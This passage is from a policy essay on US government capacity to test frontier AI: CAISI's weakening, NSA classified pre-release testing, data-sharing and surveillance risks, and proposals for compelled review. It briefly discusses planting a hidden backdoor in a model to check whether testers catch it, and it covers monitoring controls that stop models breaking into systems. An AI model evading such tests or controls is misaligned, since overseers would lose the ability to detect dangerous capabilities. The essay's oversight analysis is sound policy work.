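However, the NSA decides which models the order covers by measuring their cyber abilities, so a model that was mediocre at hacking but very good at designing a biological virus might never be covered. The Action Plan had asked CAISI to test for biological and chemical risks as well. The order doesn't mention CAISI, but it requires the agencies in charge to consult several officials, including the Commerce Secretary, acting through NIST's director.

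### Obernolte's bill

CAISI exists only at the executive branch's discretion. Rep. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican with a graduate degree in AI, introduced a bill in June to establish it in law. As introduced, the House Science Committee's *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026) would rename it the Center for AI Security and Innovation. The centre would test American and foreign models under voluntary agreements and have no power to regulate. Its director would be included in any White House process on AI policy and could send findings directly to the National Security Council. The law would expire after five years.

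The bill protects companies that cooperate. The centre would need a developer's permission to publish information the developer gave it, and no federal, state or local government could use that information to regulate the developer's related activities. That should encourage companies to be open. But if a developer hands over records showing that its model can help make a nerve agent, and then refuses to fix the model, officials would know about the danger and might still be unable to use the best evidence of it.

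The bill would also let the Commerce Secretary hire up to 15 technical experts outside the normal federal rules and pay them as much as the vice president earns. An equipped centre would need many more specialists, though not all would need special pay.

The House Science Committee approved the bill 29-0 on June 25, according to its record, after adding work on standards for AI agents and on AI that carries out AI research. The bill would authorise $20 million a year, less than the president had requested for 2027 and less than even the limited centre would cost. In Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026), Obernolte calls that level "insufficient." He offered amendments to raise it to $100 million and remove the limit of 15 experts, then withdrew both because nobody yet knew the right numbers. An authorisation only permits spending, so Congress would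 still have to appropriate the money.

By mid-September, the bill had not reached the House floor. Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reported that Obernolte hoped to combine it with related AI bills for a December vote. On November 24, the Russian newspaper Vedomosti reported in *Республиканцы в США пытаются закрепить слабое регулирование ИИ* (2026) that House Republicans wanted to pass the package before the new Congress begins on January 3. That version would give CAISI $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029.

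If they fail, the bill will lapse and someone will have to reintroduce it in a Congress where Democrats control both chambers. The unanimous committee vote suggests that CAISI itself could survive the change. The rest of the package is more contentious because it would override some state AI laws. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Obernolte's Democratic partner, Rep. Lori Trahan, may go ahead without him on a related frontier safety bill.

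### Lost directors and unpublished results

While Congress debated CAISI's future, the administration was weakening it. In April, the White House asked CAISI's director, a former Anthropic researcher, to resign after only a few days in the job. Some officials linked the request to the administration's feud with Anthropic, according to *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a June Wall Street Journal report carried by Hindustan Times. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after about three months (Stanciuc, 2026, *Head of America’s AI safety agency resigns after three months*). The head of NIST has since also served as acting director.

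In May, the White House had CAISI take down an announcement of agreements with Microsoft, Google and Elon Musk's AI company. In June, officials including Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments of models while agencies implemented the new executive order. CAISI kept testing models internally. Some administration officials resented the change because they thought the order had given a new group work that CAISI was already doing. OpenAI lobbied to preserve CAISI's role.

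There is a reasonable case for keeping some results secret, because a report that explains exactly how a model broke into a power station would help the next attacker. But CAISI could withhold the method and still publish the finding, and it had previously published useful comparisons of American and Chinese models. The halt has also outlasted its stated reason. The order's longest deadline was 60 days, which ran out at the start of August, but CAISI was still not publishing in November.

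By then, attention had moved to the White House. In the autumn, leading AI companies signed a voluntary pact to work with independent auditors. Trump then announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal work on AI. Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force* names its leaders as Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, and the heads of the Federal Trade Commission and OPM, and the Pentagon's technology chief. None of them comes from CAISI or NIST. Company-paid auditors can't fully replace government testers, because a developer can limit what the auditors see or stop using them.

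On November 8, the Associated Press reported that CAISI's officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Its sources were two former government officials who spoke anonymously. Critics feared the White House might alter or suppress findings to please the industry. Others thought being closer to the president could bring CAISI more influence and perhaps more money.

The White House did not answer the agency's specific questions. It pointed to the new force and to a report on AI risks that Trump had commissioned from his science advisers, and promised "continued U.S. leadership on SI." In June, a spokeswoman had described AI policy as a "whole-of-government effort" and praised Cairncross for protecting Americans while promoting innovation.

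CAISI was never legally independent, so the president is entitled to direct its work, and many conservatives believe he should direct the whole executive branch closely. The informality of the arrangement is more worrying, because if a White House aide asks by phone for a softer conclusion, there may be no record of who changed the report or why. A formal transfer with a named director and written procedures would give the president as much control and create a record that Congress could review.

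### How to tell a working team from a hollow one

Better measures of whether a testing team works are how many of the leading models it tested before release, how many days it had with each, and whether the developer provided a version without the usual refusals. The number of agreements, meetings and official tasks is a poor measure, since CAISI had plenty of all three when Mythos appeared.

Another good sign would be a test result that led someone to act. A developer might delay a release or add a safeguard, or a utility might fix a flaw before criminals learned of it. If two years of testing led to no such action, the models might all have been safe, or the team might have missed problems or reported them to people who did nothing. Overseers could check whether the team misses problems by giving it a model in which another laboratory had hidden a backdoor. They could also run a drill to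 measure how long a worrying result takes to become a usable warning at CISA.

AFPI's proposed quarterly report would provide another check if it included specific forecasts, such as when open models would match a particular cyberattack ability. A year later, anyone with access to the report could compare those forecasts with what had happened. A team that could forecast well would have given the government time to prepare for Mythos.

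CAISI should publish its findings even when they are unwelcome. If it criticised only Chinese models, readers would have reason to wonder what it had found in American ones. Obernolte's bill would allow but not require the director to publish assessments, so it would not prevent another halt like the one in June. Congress could require a short public summary of each major assessment, with the dangerous details in a classified version for the relevant committees.

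Outsiders can most easily judge whether the team is working by its staff turnover. Good testers can find other work quickly, and they are likely to leave if nobody uses their results. A permanent director who stayed for several years and could report bad news without losing the job would be better evidence that the team is working than renaming it again.

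## Keeping a more capable state within limits

A new president inherits the government's engineers, software and databases. Records that one administration linked to catch benefit fraud could help the next one find gun owners or protesters. This is the hardest problem for conservatives who want a capable state, because they also believe that power invites abuse and know their opponents will sometimes win elections.

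In *The Narrow Path*, a Center for Humane Technology podcast interview, Samuel Hammond said that "some kind of surveillance state probably is going to be inevitable" and that the question was what limits would govern it. He described DOGE as partly a tool for using information technology to restore the president's control over the bureaucracy. He also credited it with useful modernisation, and mentioned the Department of Health and Human Services, where people could not share files because their systems were incompatible. Fixing that would save a lot of time, but it would also remove an accidental protection for patients, because officials can't easily search records scattered across offices that can't share files.

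### The narrow corridor

In their March 2025 paper on AGI and free societies, Bullock and colleagues, including Hammond, borrow a framework from *The Narrow Corridor*, in which Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson argue that people stay free only while the state and society can each restrain the other. The corridor lies between an "absent Leviathan", a state too weak to keep order or protect rights, and a "despotic Leviathan", a state strong enough to suppress everyone else. Both the state and society keep trying to gain power, and new technology can upset the balance. Factories, for example, made mass protest easier to organise and harder to suppress.

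AGI could strengthen or weaken a state's control over its citizens. Police now review camera footage after somebody reports a crime, but software could watch every feed continuously. Individuals, meanwhile, could use AI to build financial arrangements too intricate for tax inspectors to follow. The paper examines how these pressures affect individual decisions, the structure of agencies, and the ways voters influence government.

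Its best example of an individual decision is a tax audit. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) already uses software to start audits of people who claim the Earned Income Tax Credit, a benefit for low-paid workers, because their returns are simple enough for fixed rules. Black single mothers face a disproportionate share of these audits. A more capable system could read rich people's complicated returns too, and might disregard trivial discrepancies in everyone's. But nobody can punish an AI for a bad decision, and if many agencies use the same model, they may all make the same mistake.

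The structural change is probably more dangerous. As software replaces the officials who deal with the public, a few people at the top can control more of what an agency does. The paper predicts that this will happen unless governments deliberately keep control dispersed. Carrying out an illegal order currently takes many people, some of whom may refuse, resign or call a journalist. Forethought's *Liberalism Forever*, a podcast episode, discusses the extreme case, in which a ruler with loyal AI officials and soldiers no longer needs human supporters.

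AI could also change elections and public consultations. Bullock and colleagues discuss "digital twins", AI models that could each express a citizen's views on hundreds of policies. These might give busy people more influence, but whoever ran the system could distort what the government heard.

The paper's proposed safeguards vary in how much they would tell an official to do:

| Safeguard | What it involves | How concrete it is |
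|---|---|---|
| Privacy technology | Analysing encrypted records without reading them, with narrow legal exceptions | Fairly concrete on methods, but assigns no agency or deadline |
| Explainable AI | Research into how models reach decisions | A research goal |
| Mixed human and AI agencies | People keep judgment and responsibility | Vague about which decisions people must make |
| Public participation | Large online consultations and digital twins | Part working example, part speculation |
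| Democratic oversight | AI officials answer to elected ones | A goal without a procedure |
| New rules for private AI | Updated standards and competition law | Little more than a heading |
| Planning ahead | Scenarios, threat modelling and small trials | Usable methods, but nobody has the job |

The working example is Community Notes on the social network X, which favours corrections that users with different politics agree are helpful. Anyone can inspect its algorithm. Most of the other safeguards depend on the executive's willingness to be restrained. Privacy technology depends least on that willingness, because an agency can't hand over records it has no way to read.

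The corridor is also hard to use as a guide because its boundaries aren't defined. A libertarian and a DOGE engineer could both accept the framework and still disagree about whether Washington is now too strong or too weak.

### When every breach is detected

Hammond and his co-authors are more specific about "perfect enforcement", in which cheap monitoring lets the government punish minor offences it used to miss. Their example is the rolling stop, when a driver slows down at a stop sign without quite stopping. Police usually ignore it at an empty junction. In 2022, however, the federal road safety regulator had Tesla recall its self-driving software for doing the same thing. (The paper says the software learned the habit from human drivers, but Tesla had included it as a feature.)

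Suppose a commuter makes four rolling stops on each of 250 working days a year, the police catch one of those stops, and the fine is $93. Streetsblog USA's *Automated Enforcement* gives that amount for Santa Monica's automatic tickets for blocking a bike lane.

| Enforcement | Rolling stops a year | Fines imposed | Annual cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occasional police patrols | 1,000 | 1 | $93 |
| Every breach detected, same driving | 1,000 | 1,000 | $93,000 |
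| Every breach detected, 90% fewer breaches | 100 | 100 | $9,300 |

The second row is unrealistic, because almost anyone would change their driving after the first week. The third row, in which the commuter breaks the law a tenth as often as before and pays 100 times as much, is more plausible. Speeding violations fell by about 90 percent after cameras went up on a major road in the Philadelphia area.

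A $93 fine makes sense when drivers are rarely caught, because the penalty has to be large enough to deter them despite the low odds. If detection were certain, a fine of about nine cents would cost this commuter the same as now. A legislature might reasonably choose a higher fine, since cameras prevent crashes and some junctions are dangerous. But until it set a new one, the old fine would apply to a situation nobody had in mind when setting it. Woodrow Hartzog, a law professor, makes a similar point about speed limits in Hot Air's *Why robocops need to be less efficient than human cops* (2014). Lawmakers assumed that police would enforce the limits much of the time, but with some discretion. Programming the software to ticket one speeder in four would restore the leniency, but someone would have to justify that choice to the victim's family if an unticketed speeder killed a person.

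In *The False Allure of Perfect Enforcement*, an Anchoring Truths essay for a conservative legal institute, the lawyer Steven Foster argues that people who obey only because they are always watched lose the habit of judging for themselves. He also values the chances that prosecutors, judges, juries and governors now have to show mercy. Foster still sets out a respectable case for perfect enforcement. If cameras fined everyone who drove one mile per hour over the limit, angry voters would soon get the limit raised. A machine would also treat a senator and a cleaner alike. Bad laws would become visible, and Bullock and colleagues likewise expect automation to expose outdated laws.

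The defence works only if the government punishes everyone it detects. Suppose it records all 1,000 rolling stops but sends out fines only when an official asks for them. The official could then demand thousands of dollars from nearly any driver, and could single out a journalist or a political donor. Legislators would feel no pressure to change the law, because most voters would never be fined. For someone who wants limited government, this is worse than universal enforcement, and it is easier to set up.

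Foster hopes the Fourth Amendment, which restricts searches, would help. The Supreme Court has held that police generally need a warrant to scan a home with a thermal camera or to collect months of a phone's location history. Those cases concern information the government went out and gathered, so they offer much less protection for what people have already told it on a tax return or benefits form.

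### Pooled records and immigration enforcement

In March 2025, Trump ordered agencies to remove barriers to sharing unclassified data with each other, with the stated aim of stopping waste, fraud and abuse. Immigration enforcement soon became the main test of this policy.

That April, the Treasury agreed to give Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) the addresses of certain immigrants. Tax records are normally confidential, but the government relied on a legal exception for some criminal investigations. ICE requested addresses for about 1.28 million people, and the IRS found matches for about 47,000. A list that long is hard to reconcile with an exception meant for particular investigations. A federal judge in Washington refused to block the agreement in May, but in November another, Colleen Kollar-Kotelly, halted the sharing because she found that the IRS had probably broken the law.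 An appeals court sided with the government in the earlier case in February 2026, so neither side had won outright.

Health officials also gave immigration authorities data from Medicaid, the health programme for people on low incomes. They argued that this ensured benefits went only to eligible people, and that immigration law entitled the authorities to the data. In August 2025, Judge Vince Chhabria in San Francisco blocked the use of the data for deportations in 20 states. In December, he ruled that the law allowed the government to share basic details such as addresses and citizenship, but he still barred it from sharing medical information. The distinction was sensible, though officers may need only an address to make an arrest.

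The Supreme Court was more willing to trust the executive. In June 2025, it let DOGE staff see Social Security records while a lawsuit continued, after the government argued that they needed access to modernise systems and detect fraud. A lower court has since ruled that OPM violated the Privacy Act when it gave DOGE broad access to personnel records.

These disputes mostly involve ordinary databases. AI played a more direct role at the State Department, where officials told reporters in March 2025 that they would use it to search foreign students' social media for posts supporting Hamas. The government argued that a visa is a privilege it may withdraw from people who support terrorists. In September, Judge William Young in Boston ruled that the wider campaign to deport pro-Palestinian students and academics violated the First Amendment. The software may have mattered less than the publicity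 suggested, since an official testified that most of the names his team examined came from a private website. ICE has also hired Palantir, for about $30 million, to build a system that helps select people for removal and tracks whether they leave. The agency says it wants to concentrate on violent criminals and people who overstay their visas.

Supporters of sharing data between agencies can fairly point out that immigration law is valid law, that Trump campaigned on enforcing it, and that the government can't find duplicate benefit claims without comparing records. But immigrants gave the IRS their addresses because the government had promised to keep them confidential. If they stop filing returns, the Treasury loses both the tax and the information. A court order to stop the sharing wouldn't undo what ICE officers have already learned.

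### Secret tests of frontier models

Dean Ball warned on The Cognitive Revolution in June 2026 that if the government monopolised frontier AI, the consequences for civil liberties could be very scary, whoever was president. Ball was about to join OpenAI, which has a strong commercial interest in releasing its models without government interference, so there is reason to check his argument against the text of the order he was criticising.

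Trump's June 2 order on AI security, as published by the White House, makes participation voluntary and creates no licensing system, so it gives nobody a monopoly. Ball was objecting to where the arrangement might lead. The National Security Agency (NSA) tests models against a secret standard, and the government also helps choose the "trusted partners" that get early access. A&O Shearman's *Trump administration issues executive order on AI and cybersecurity* points out that the order has no criteria for choosing them. If officials then asked a company to delay a model's public release, outsiders might never learn that the model existed.

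A company could refuse, at some risk. Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026) lists procurement, research funding and export controls among the government's sources of leverage. An analyst at the Cato Institute, quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*, feared that officials could use the choice of partners against companies they were in conflict with. Even without a licensing law, the government's export controls led to the withdrawal of Anthropic's Fable model later in June. The restriction took effect within hours. Fable was back by early July, according to Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026).

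Ball also thinks secrecy leads to worse decisions. When models are public, thousands of people work out how to handle them at once. He estimated that about 20 people were improvising the new system, and that 15 of them had little background in AI. This argument doesn't depend on anyone in government having bad intentions.

The case for classification is strong too. Hickok (2026), in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, criticises the order but acknowledges that a public benchmark would help adversaries work out which attacks the government can detect. In CyberScoop's *Five Eyes alliance say advanced AI hacking models months away*, the NSA, the cybersecurity agency CISA and their foreign counterparts predict that frontier models will transform hacking and defence within months. Few civilian offices have the NSA's expertise, as Ball agreed. A former official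 told CyberScoop that earlier government tests had involved "a lot of hand holding" by the companies, and that agencies now felt ready to test models themselves.

These reasons justify keeping the test questions secret, but not keeping the public from knowing how many models the NSA has tested, how the government picks partners, or whether it has asked anyone to delay a release. Hickok notes that the order doesn't require an unclassified summary for Congress or give a role to GAO, Congress's auditor. Both would be easy to add.

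The NSA also wants to use the models it tests. "We want access to all the models," its deputy director said in Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026). An agency that finds a new way to break into foreign networks during a test has an obvious reason to keep it secret, even if American hospitals have the same weakness. The order calls for "appropriate" limits on how the government uses a model it receives, but lets the agencies define them. Ball cited some reassuring reports that the NSA had respected Anthropic's ban on domestic mass surveillance while the Pentagon, its parent department, was fighting the company over it.

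A complete state monopoly on AI seems unlikely while companies can publish open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The White House told developers in August that its testing programme would not cover these models, according to Nextgov's *Top cyber official wants US open-source AI adopted worldwide* (2026). The exemption protects public access, but it also means the programme won't test models that nobody can recall after release.

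Conservatives disagree about what to do next. The America First Policy Institute wants to require disclosure of any system at or above the classified benchmark, whatever its stage of development. That would give officials earlier warning of dangerous abilities and also let them learn of the most powerful models long before anyone else.

### Which checks would hold

The checks on a more capable state differ in who can trigger them and how well they would work against an administration determined to evade them.

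| Check | Who can trigger it | Against a hostile executive |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | Congress, usually with the president's signature | Outlasts a president, but needs someone to enforce it |
| Inspectors general | The inspector, often after a tip from staff | Weak, because the president can dismiss them |
| Courts | Anyone who can show that they were harmed | Fairly strong, but slow, and secrecy can hide the harm |
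| Logs of searches and decisions | Any auditor or judge who can obtain them | Strong only if someone outside the agency holds a copy |
| Published inventories | Journalists, researchers and members of Congress | Weak, because agencies write their own entries |
| Separating testing from use | The president by order, or Congress by law | Weak unless Congress writes it into law |

In January 2025, Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general, who investigate misconduct inside agencies. A federal judge ruled that September that he had broken the law by not giving Congress 30 days' notice and his reasons, but she did not reinstate them because he could give notice and dismiss them again. The administration has also made it easier to dismiss ordinary officials who might report misuse, if their posts are on its new policy schedule.

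Statutes and courts have imposed most of the limits so far, and they work best together. The judges in the tax and personnel cases could intervene because Congress had passed strict confidentiality laws in the 1970s, after the Nixon administration tried to use tax records against its enemies. The June order gives the public no comparable protection, and by its own terms it creates no rights anyone can enforce in court. People can still sue for information. *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework* (Hale, 2026) reports a September case over how little agencies had disclosed about their tests of frontier models. But freedom-of-information law lets the government withhold properly classified records, so such a suit may reveal little about the tests themselves.

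Members of Congress can also question the executive branch directly. In June, Republican Senator Ted Budd wrote to the White House about reports that it had stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments of models (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). But a letter, even from a member of the president's own party, has much less force than a condition attached to an agency's budget.

Logs can show what happened even when everyone involved has a reason to forget. In the Social Security case, the agency lacked good ones. In January 2026, the Justice Department told the court that DOGE staff had shared data through an unapproved outside server, and that the agency could not determine exactly what they had put there. The Supreme Court had allowed DOGE access to the agency's data seven months earlier. Inventories of AI uses would not have revealed the sharing either, since they list systems and not searches.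 A 2022 law requires most agencies to keep these inventories, but the requirement lasts only five years.

Separating testing from use would address the NSA's conflict of interest. CAISI was closer to that arrangement, as a civilian office that tested frontier systems and had no intelligence mission, but the White House has reportedly taken informal control of it. Congress could let the NSA keep running the classified tests but require it to send the results to a separate office and to the intelligence committees, and bar it from using a model in operations during the test period.

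AI might provide another check. O'Keefe et al. (2025) propose "law-following AIs", agents that serve their users loyally but refuse illegal orders. These could replace some of the resistance lost when software takes over from officials. An agent that refused to search tax records without legal authority would protect people even if there were no inspectors general left. But somebody has to decide what the law forbids, and an administration that controls the model could retrain it or buy a more obedient one. The refusals would be much harder to remove if Congress made them a condition of buying the software and had outsiders test for them.

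The most durable arrangement for a linked benefits database would probably combine several of these checks. Congress could list the permitted uses in law and let people sue for a fixed sum if officials searched their records for any other purpose. The system could automatically send a copy of every search record to GAO, which works for Congress, not the president. Agencies would have to build this in from the start, which they are unlikely to do if they adopt AI in a rush. A president could still order an agency to stop sending the copies, but GAO would notice within a day, and Congress would have a specific breach to investigate.

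## Whether capacity replaces regulation or prepares for it

Suppose government testers find that an unreleased AI model can disable hospital networks, and its developer still plans to release it next week. The testers can warn the company and the hospitals, and federal agencies can refuse to buy the model, but no federal AI law lets an official order the company to wait. The government can improvise, as it did in June 2026 when export controls led to the withdrawal of Anthropic's Fable model, but it has no settled procedure for delaying a release. Supporters of a more capable state agree that the government should have such testers but disagree about whether it should also get new legal powers.

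### Three views of what capacity is for

Much of the Trump administration treats capacity as a substitute for regulation. On this view, officials can deal with most dangers under existing law if they understand AI, buy it carefully and test it with the companies' cooperation. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence and Trump's AI czar since October 2026, says that consumer-protection and product-liability laws can already address harm from AI (Asianet Newsable, *Trump Names Jay Clayton AI Czar, Head Of 'Super Intelligence Force'*). The vice president has praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles 2026, *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*).

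The America First Policy Institute (AFPI) would use the government's foresight to guide deregulation. It doesn't perfectly fit the view that state capacity replaces regulation, because it also wants to require developers to disclose their most powerful systems.

Clayton compared AI to aviation, where he said the country had promoted the industry and safety together, and to his time as chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Both examples weaken his case, because the agencies involved have legal authority as well as expert staff. An airline can't carry passengers in a type of aircraft that the government hasn't certified, and a company that sells shares to the public must file disclosures with the SEC.

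Other people see capacity as preparation for regulating later. Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, make the fullest case for this. They would avoid heavy rules while nobody knows what the technology will need, and build up the government's information, staff and legal tools so that it can act competently if a serious danger appears. (This is Charlie Bullock, not the Bullock who wrote with Samuel Hammond about AGI and free societies.)

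A stricter view is that government needs both capacity and legal power. Testers who depend on a company's goodwill see only what it chooses to show them, and officials with the power to stop a release may stop the wrong one if they lack good testers. Rep. Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, argued in November that voluntary testing can't replace national security oversight, MeriTalk reports. Daniel Ho of Stanford, quoted in Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*, also wants a system for reporting harmful incidents, because tests before release cannot find every risk. The Leadership Now Project, a business leaders' group, has called for mandatory incident reports and for government power to halt catastrophically risky models, according to Lau and colleagues.

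Some Republicans also see state capacity as a complement to regulation. Rep. Jay Obernolte wrote the bill that would put CAISI into law without giving it any power to regulate. A month later he introduced the FRONTIER Act, which would let the Commerce Secretary suspend a dangerous model.

### Radical optionality

Winter and Bullock's argument rests on four assumptions:

1. AI that changes the world as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution may arrive within ten years.
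2. Nobody knows what it will be able to do, what benefits and risks it will bring, or how best to manage them.
3. A technology that powerful, with military as well as civilian uses, will inevitably need some government oversight.
4. Building the institutions for this takes years, so governments can't wait until the technology exists.

The claim that institutions take years to build is the easiest to support, given the slow start of the U.S. Tech Force and the government's scramble over Claude Mythos.

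Libertarians are more likely to object to the claim about oversight. Winter and Bullock cite Adam Thierer, who would limit the government to enforcing existing laws and helping industry write voluntary standards. They reply that hardly anyone would let private citizens buy nuclear weapons. This shows that some technologies need rules, but AI, unlike nuclear weapons, has ordinary uses such as accounting, and a model that can attack a hospital's network may also be the best tool for defending it. Clayton could accept that AI needs oversight and still say that existing law provides enough.

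Winter and Bullock have good historical reasons to avoid detailed rules early on. In 1992, Congress passed a law on home audio taping that the personal computer soon made mostly obsolete. In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, a safety bill that would have covered only models costing more than $100 million to train, but the governor vetoed it. A few months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading model built on an earlier one whose final training run had apparently cost less than $6 million. Winter and Bullock would therefore let an agency define which models count as "frontier" and update the definition regularly. They also favor rules that take effect only when a specified event occurs.

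Much of their programme would cost only taxpayers. Congress would write CAISI into law and fund it, agencies would pay experts more, and a reserve of private specialists would stand ready for emergencies. The rest would require developers to publish some safety information and report more sensitive details to the government, and would bar them from punishing employees who warned officials of a serious danger. Later, auditors would check whether each company's safety plan was adequate and whether the company followed it.

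A company that must file reports by law is already regulated, although Winter and Bullock present mandatory reporting as preparing to regulate instead of regulating. They are right that the burden can be light. Under a rule proposed by the Biden administration, about five companies would each have emailed the Commerce Department every few months, though compiling the test results and security details would have taken much longer than sending the emails. The companies did not object to the basic idea, but some conservatives objected to the rule's legal basis, the Defense Production Act. The government abandoned the rule after Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI.

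Conservatives may also worry that officials with more capacity will look for reasons to use it. Winter and Bullock accept that this could happen, and rely on Congress and the White House to supervise the agencies. They leave broader emergency powers out of their programme because a government could use such powers against its enemies, and cite the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic as an example.

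Winter and Bullock's caution is understandable, but in the hospital case the government would have good information and good staff and still need Congress to pass a law within a week. They note that Congress is slow and enacted only 27 bills in 2023. Congress could instead pass a rule in advance that takes effect if a test finds a specified danger. Officials would then have legal power as well as their new expertise, which is what people who see capacity and regulation as complements have always wanted.

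### What a 5 percent chance is worth

Winter and Bullock want governments to spend "an almost unlimited amount of money, effort, and political capital" on keeping their options open. They argue that a 5 percent chance of some positive effect on such an important technology would justify a measure "a thousand times over," even if the measure had a 95 percent chance of being a waste.

At those odds, a measure breaks even if its benefits, when it works, are 20 times its cost. A fully equipped CAISI would cost $84 million a year, so it would need to produce $1.68 billion in benefits:

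0.05 × $1.68 billion = $84 million

That seems achievable. The FRONTIER Act counts an incident as catastrophic if it does more than $1 billion in property damage, so preventing two such incidents would be more than enough. But to justify the cost a thousand times over, the centre would need to produce $1.68 trillion in benefits for each year of funding. It might do that if its work decided how a second industrial revolution turned out, but "some positive impact" could mean much less. A 5 percent chance of saving one water company $10 million by helping it fix a flaw would be worth only $500,000.

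The argument also weakens as spending rises. Suppose doubling the budget to $168 million raised the chance of success from 5 to 6 percent. Success would then have to be worth at least $8.4 billion to justify the second $84 million. The real return could be even lower, because few people can test frontier models well and extra money doesn't quickly add to their number.

A measure can also do harm. If the government collected every developer's security details in one office, a foreign spy might steal them all. A 1 percent chance of an $8.4 billion loss would cancel the expected gain from the first $84 million. Winter and Bullock warn against counterproductive measures, but their example omits this risk. The calculation strongly supports funding CAISI properly but only weakly supports nearly unlimited spending. Political capital is especially limited, so a member of Congress who uses it to win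 compulsory reporting may have less left for CAISI's budget.

### How Dean Ball's view has changed

Dean Ball, who drafted most of the AI Action Plan, opposed SB 1047 in 2024. A year later, impressed by new reasoning models, he supported its successor, SB 53, which makes large developers publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks.

In his September 2025 interview with Wiblin, Ball put the chance of superintelligence within 20 years at 80 to 90 percent, but considered most proposals for governing it premature. He thought a democratic government was "sort of meant to be reactive," and that early rules could lock the country into a bad arrangement. For example, nobody knew whether future models would keep learning after release, and models that did would require a completely different kind of rule. He also feared that a central AI regulator would protect the jobs of whichever groups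 lobbied it best.

Ball made exceptions for transparency requirements and whistleblower protections because they would help in almost any future. For AI, he preferred something like bank supervision to the approval process for drugs, since AI products change constantly. The government would charter and audit private bodies that would examine how companies manage their risks.

By May 2026, he was much more impatient. He and an official from the other party, who had worked on AI policy under a different president, wrote in the New York Times that AI already posed immediate risks to national security. They warned that without a change of course, AI would "overwhelm the capacity of a distracted and sclerotic U.S. government" to manage its development. The passage appears in Currier (2026), *A.I. Is a National Security Risk. We Aren't Doing Nearly Enough*, a blog post that reproduces the article's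 opening.

A government can hardly be both properly reactive and dangerously slow, so Ball had changed his mind at least about timing. He still did not trust the state with everything, and a month later he warned against a government monopoly on frontier AI. His views best fit the position that capacity prepares for regulation. He has wanted some compulsory disclosure since 2025, and has become more worried that the preparation will come too late.

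### The accord and the Super Intelligence Force

On September 29, 2026, six technology executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page agreement. They came from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord* describes four layers of protection:

- internal controls that monitor what models can do, including in hacking and biology, and stop them from breaking into other systems by accident;
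- an internal team that checks whether those controls work;
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator;
- an independent committee of the company's board, which receives the reviewers' reports.

Trump called the accord "morally binding." It has no legal force, though it says its measures could eventually become law or regulation. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarised the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Microsoft's chief executive attended the meeting but did not sign.

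The accord needs almost no government capacity, because the reports go to each company's own board, but it does need skilled outside auditors. A few organisations, such as METR and Apollo Research, already evaluate frontier models, but Gottheimer argues that outside testers lack the capacity and security clearances to replace government reviews. According to iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026), a Czech report from early December, the companies have promised to create the internal teams and hire the auditors by the end of 2026, and their oversight committees are to meet by January 31, 2027.

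Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, led by Clayton, on October 4, according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* (2026). The force has 120 days, until about February 1, to report on AI's risks and opportunities and the government's role. The companies' deadline for their committee meetings is only a day earlier, so the report will include little evidence of whether the accord works.

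The Force's charter leans heavily towards capacity as a substitute for regulation. Hindustan Times' *US intelligence chief Jay Clayton named Trump's AI czar* reports that the charter treats industry as the main manager of risk and calls for ways to strengthen the federal response under existing legal authority. The government can extend the Force's work or transfer it to an agency. The Justice Department has set up its own task force to coordinate prosecutions and lawsuits involving AI. Bracewell's *The Implications Of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) says it will also advise on proposals that promote innovation "without burdensome regulation." Prosecutors usually act after the damage is done, and a lawsuit can't recover more money than the company can pay.

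The Force is well placed to coordinate agencies because its members include the vice president and the defense secretary. It is less clear who will do the technical work. Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?* notes that Clayton is a lawyer and former financial regulator, not an AI researcher, and he and his three vice chairs all have other demanding jobs. CAISI could supply some of the expertise, but it has very few staff to spare.

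At a November 12 meeting, the Force heard about progress on national standards for developers to report security incidents, according to UA.News' *Trump group discusses reporting AI-powered cyberattacks*. Members also discussed how to encourage banks, power companies and emergency services to disclose attacks without fear of legal trouble. A 2015 law that protects some of this information-sharing was due to expire in December. Because the charter relies on existing authority, the new standards will probably be voluntary unless an agency finds an existing law that can make them binding.

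### Two bills that would compel companies

Gottheimer and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, introduced the American AI Security Act on November 10. Developers would have to give the National Security Agency (NSA) access to a covered model before first releasing it and before deploying a substantially changed version. They would also have to provide information about training, safety tests and deployment plans. The NSA would have 30 days, with the option of 30 more, to look for dangerous abilities in hacking or in chemical, biological or radiological weapons. Generally, the company could deploy the model only if it followed the agency's recommendations.

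The bill assumes that the NSA can test many models quickly. If six companies each released a new or substantially changed model every two months, the NSA would have to do 36 reviews a year. It would have about three under way at any time if each took 30 days, or about six if each took 60. The agency has strong cyber expertise but would probably need help from other departments with biology and chemistry.

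Under the bill, a company may deploy its model if the government misses the deadline. With too few testers, the compulsory review would therefore become little more than a delay of one or two months. If companies instead had to wait for approval, the same shortage could keep a harmless model off the market for a year. The default determines whether the public or the company suffers when the government is slow, but it would rarely apply if the government had enough testers.

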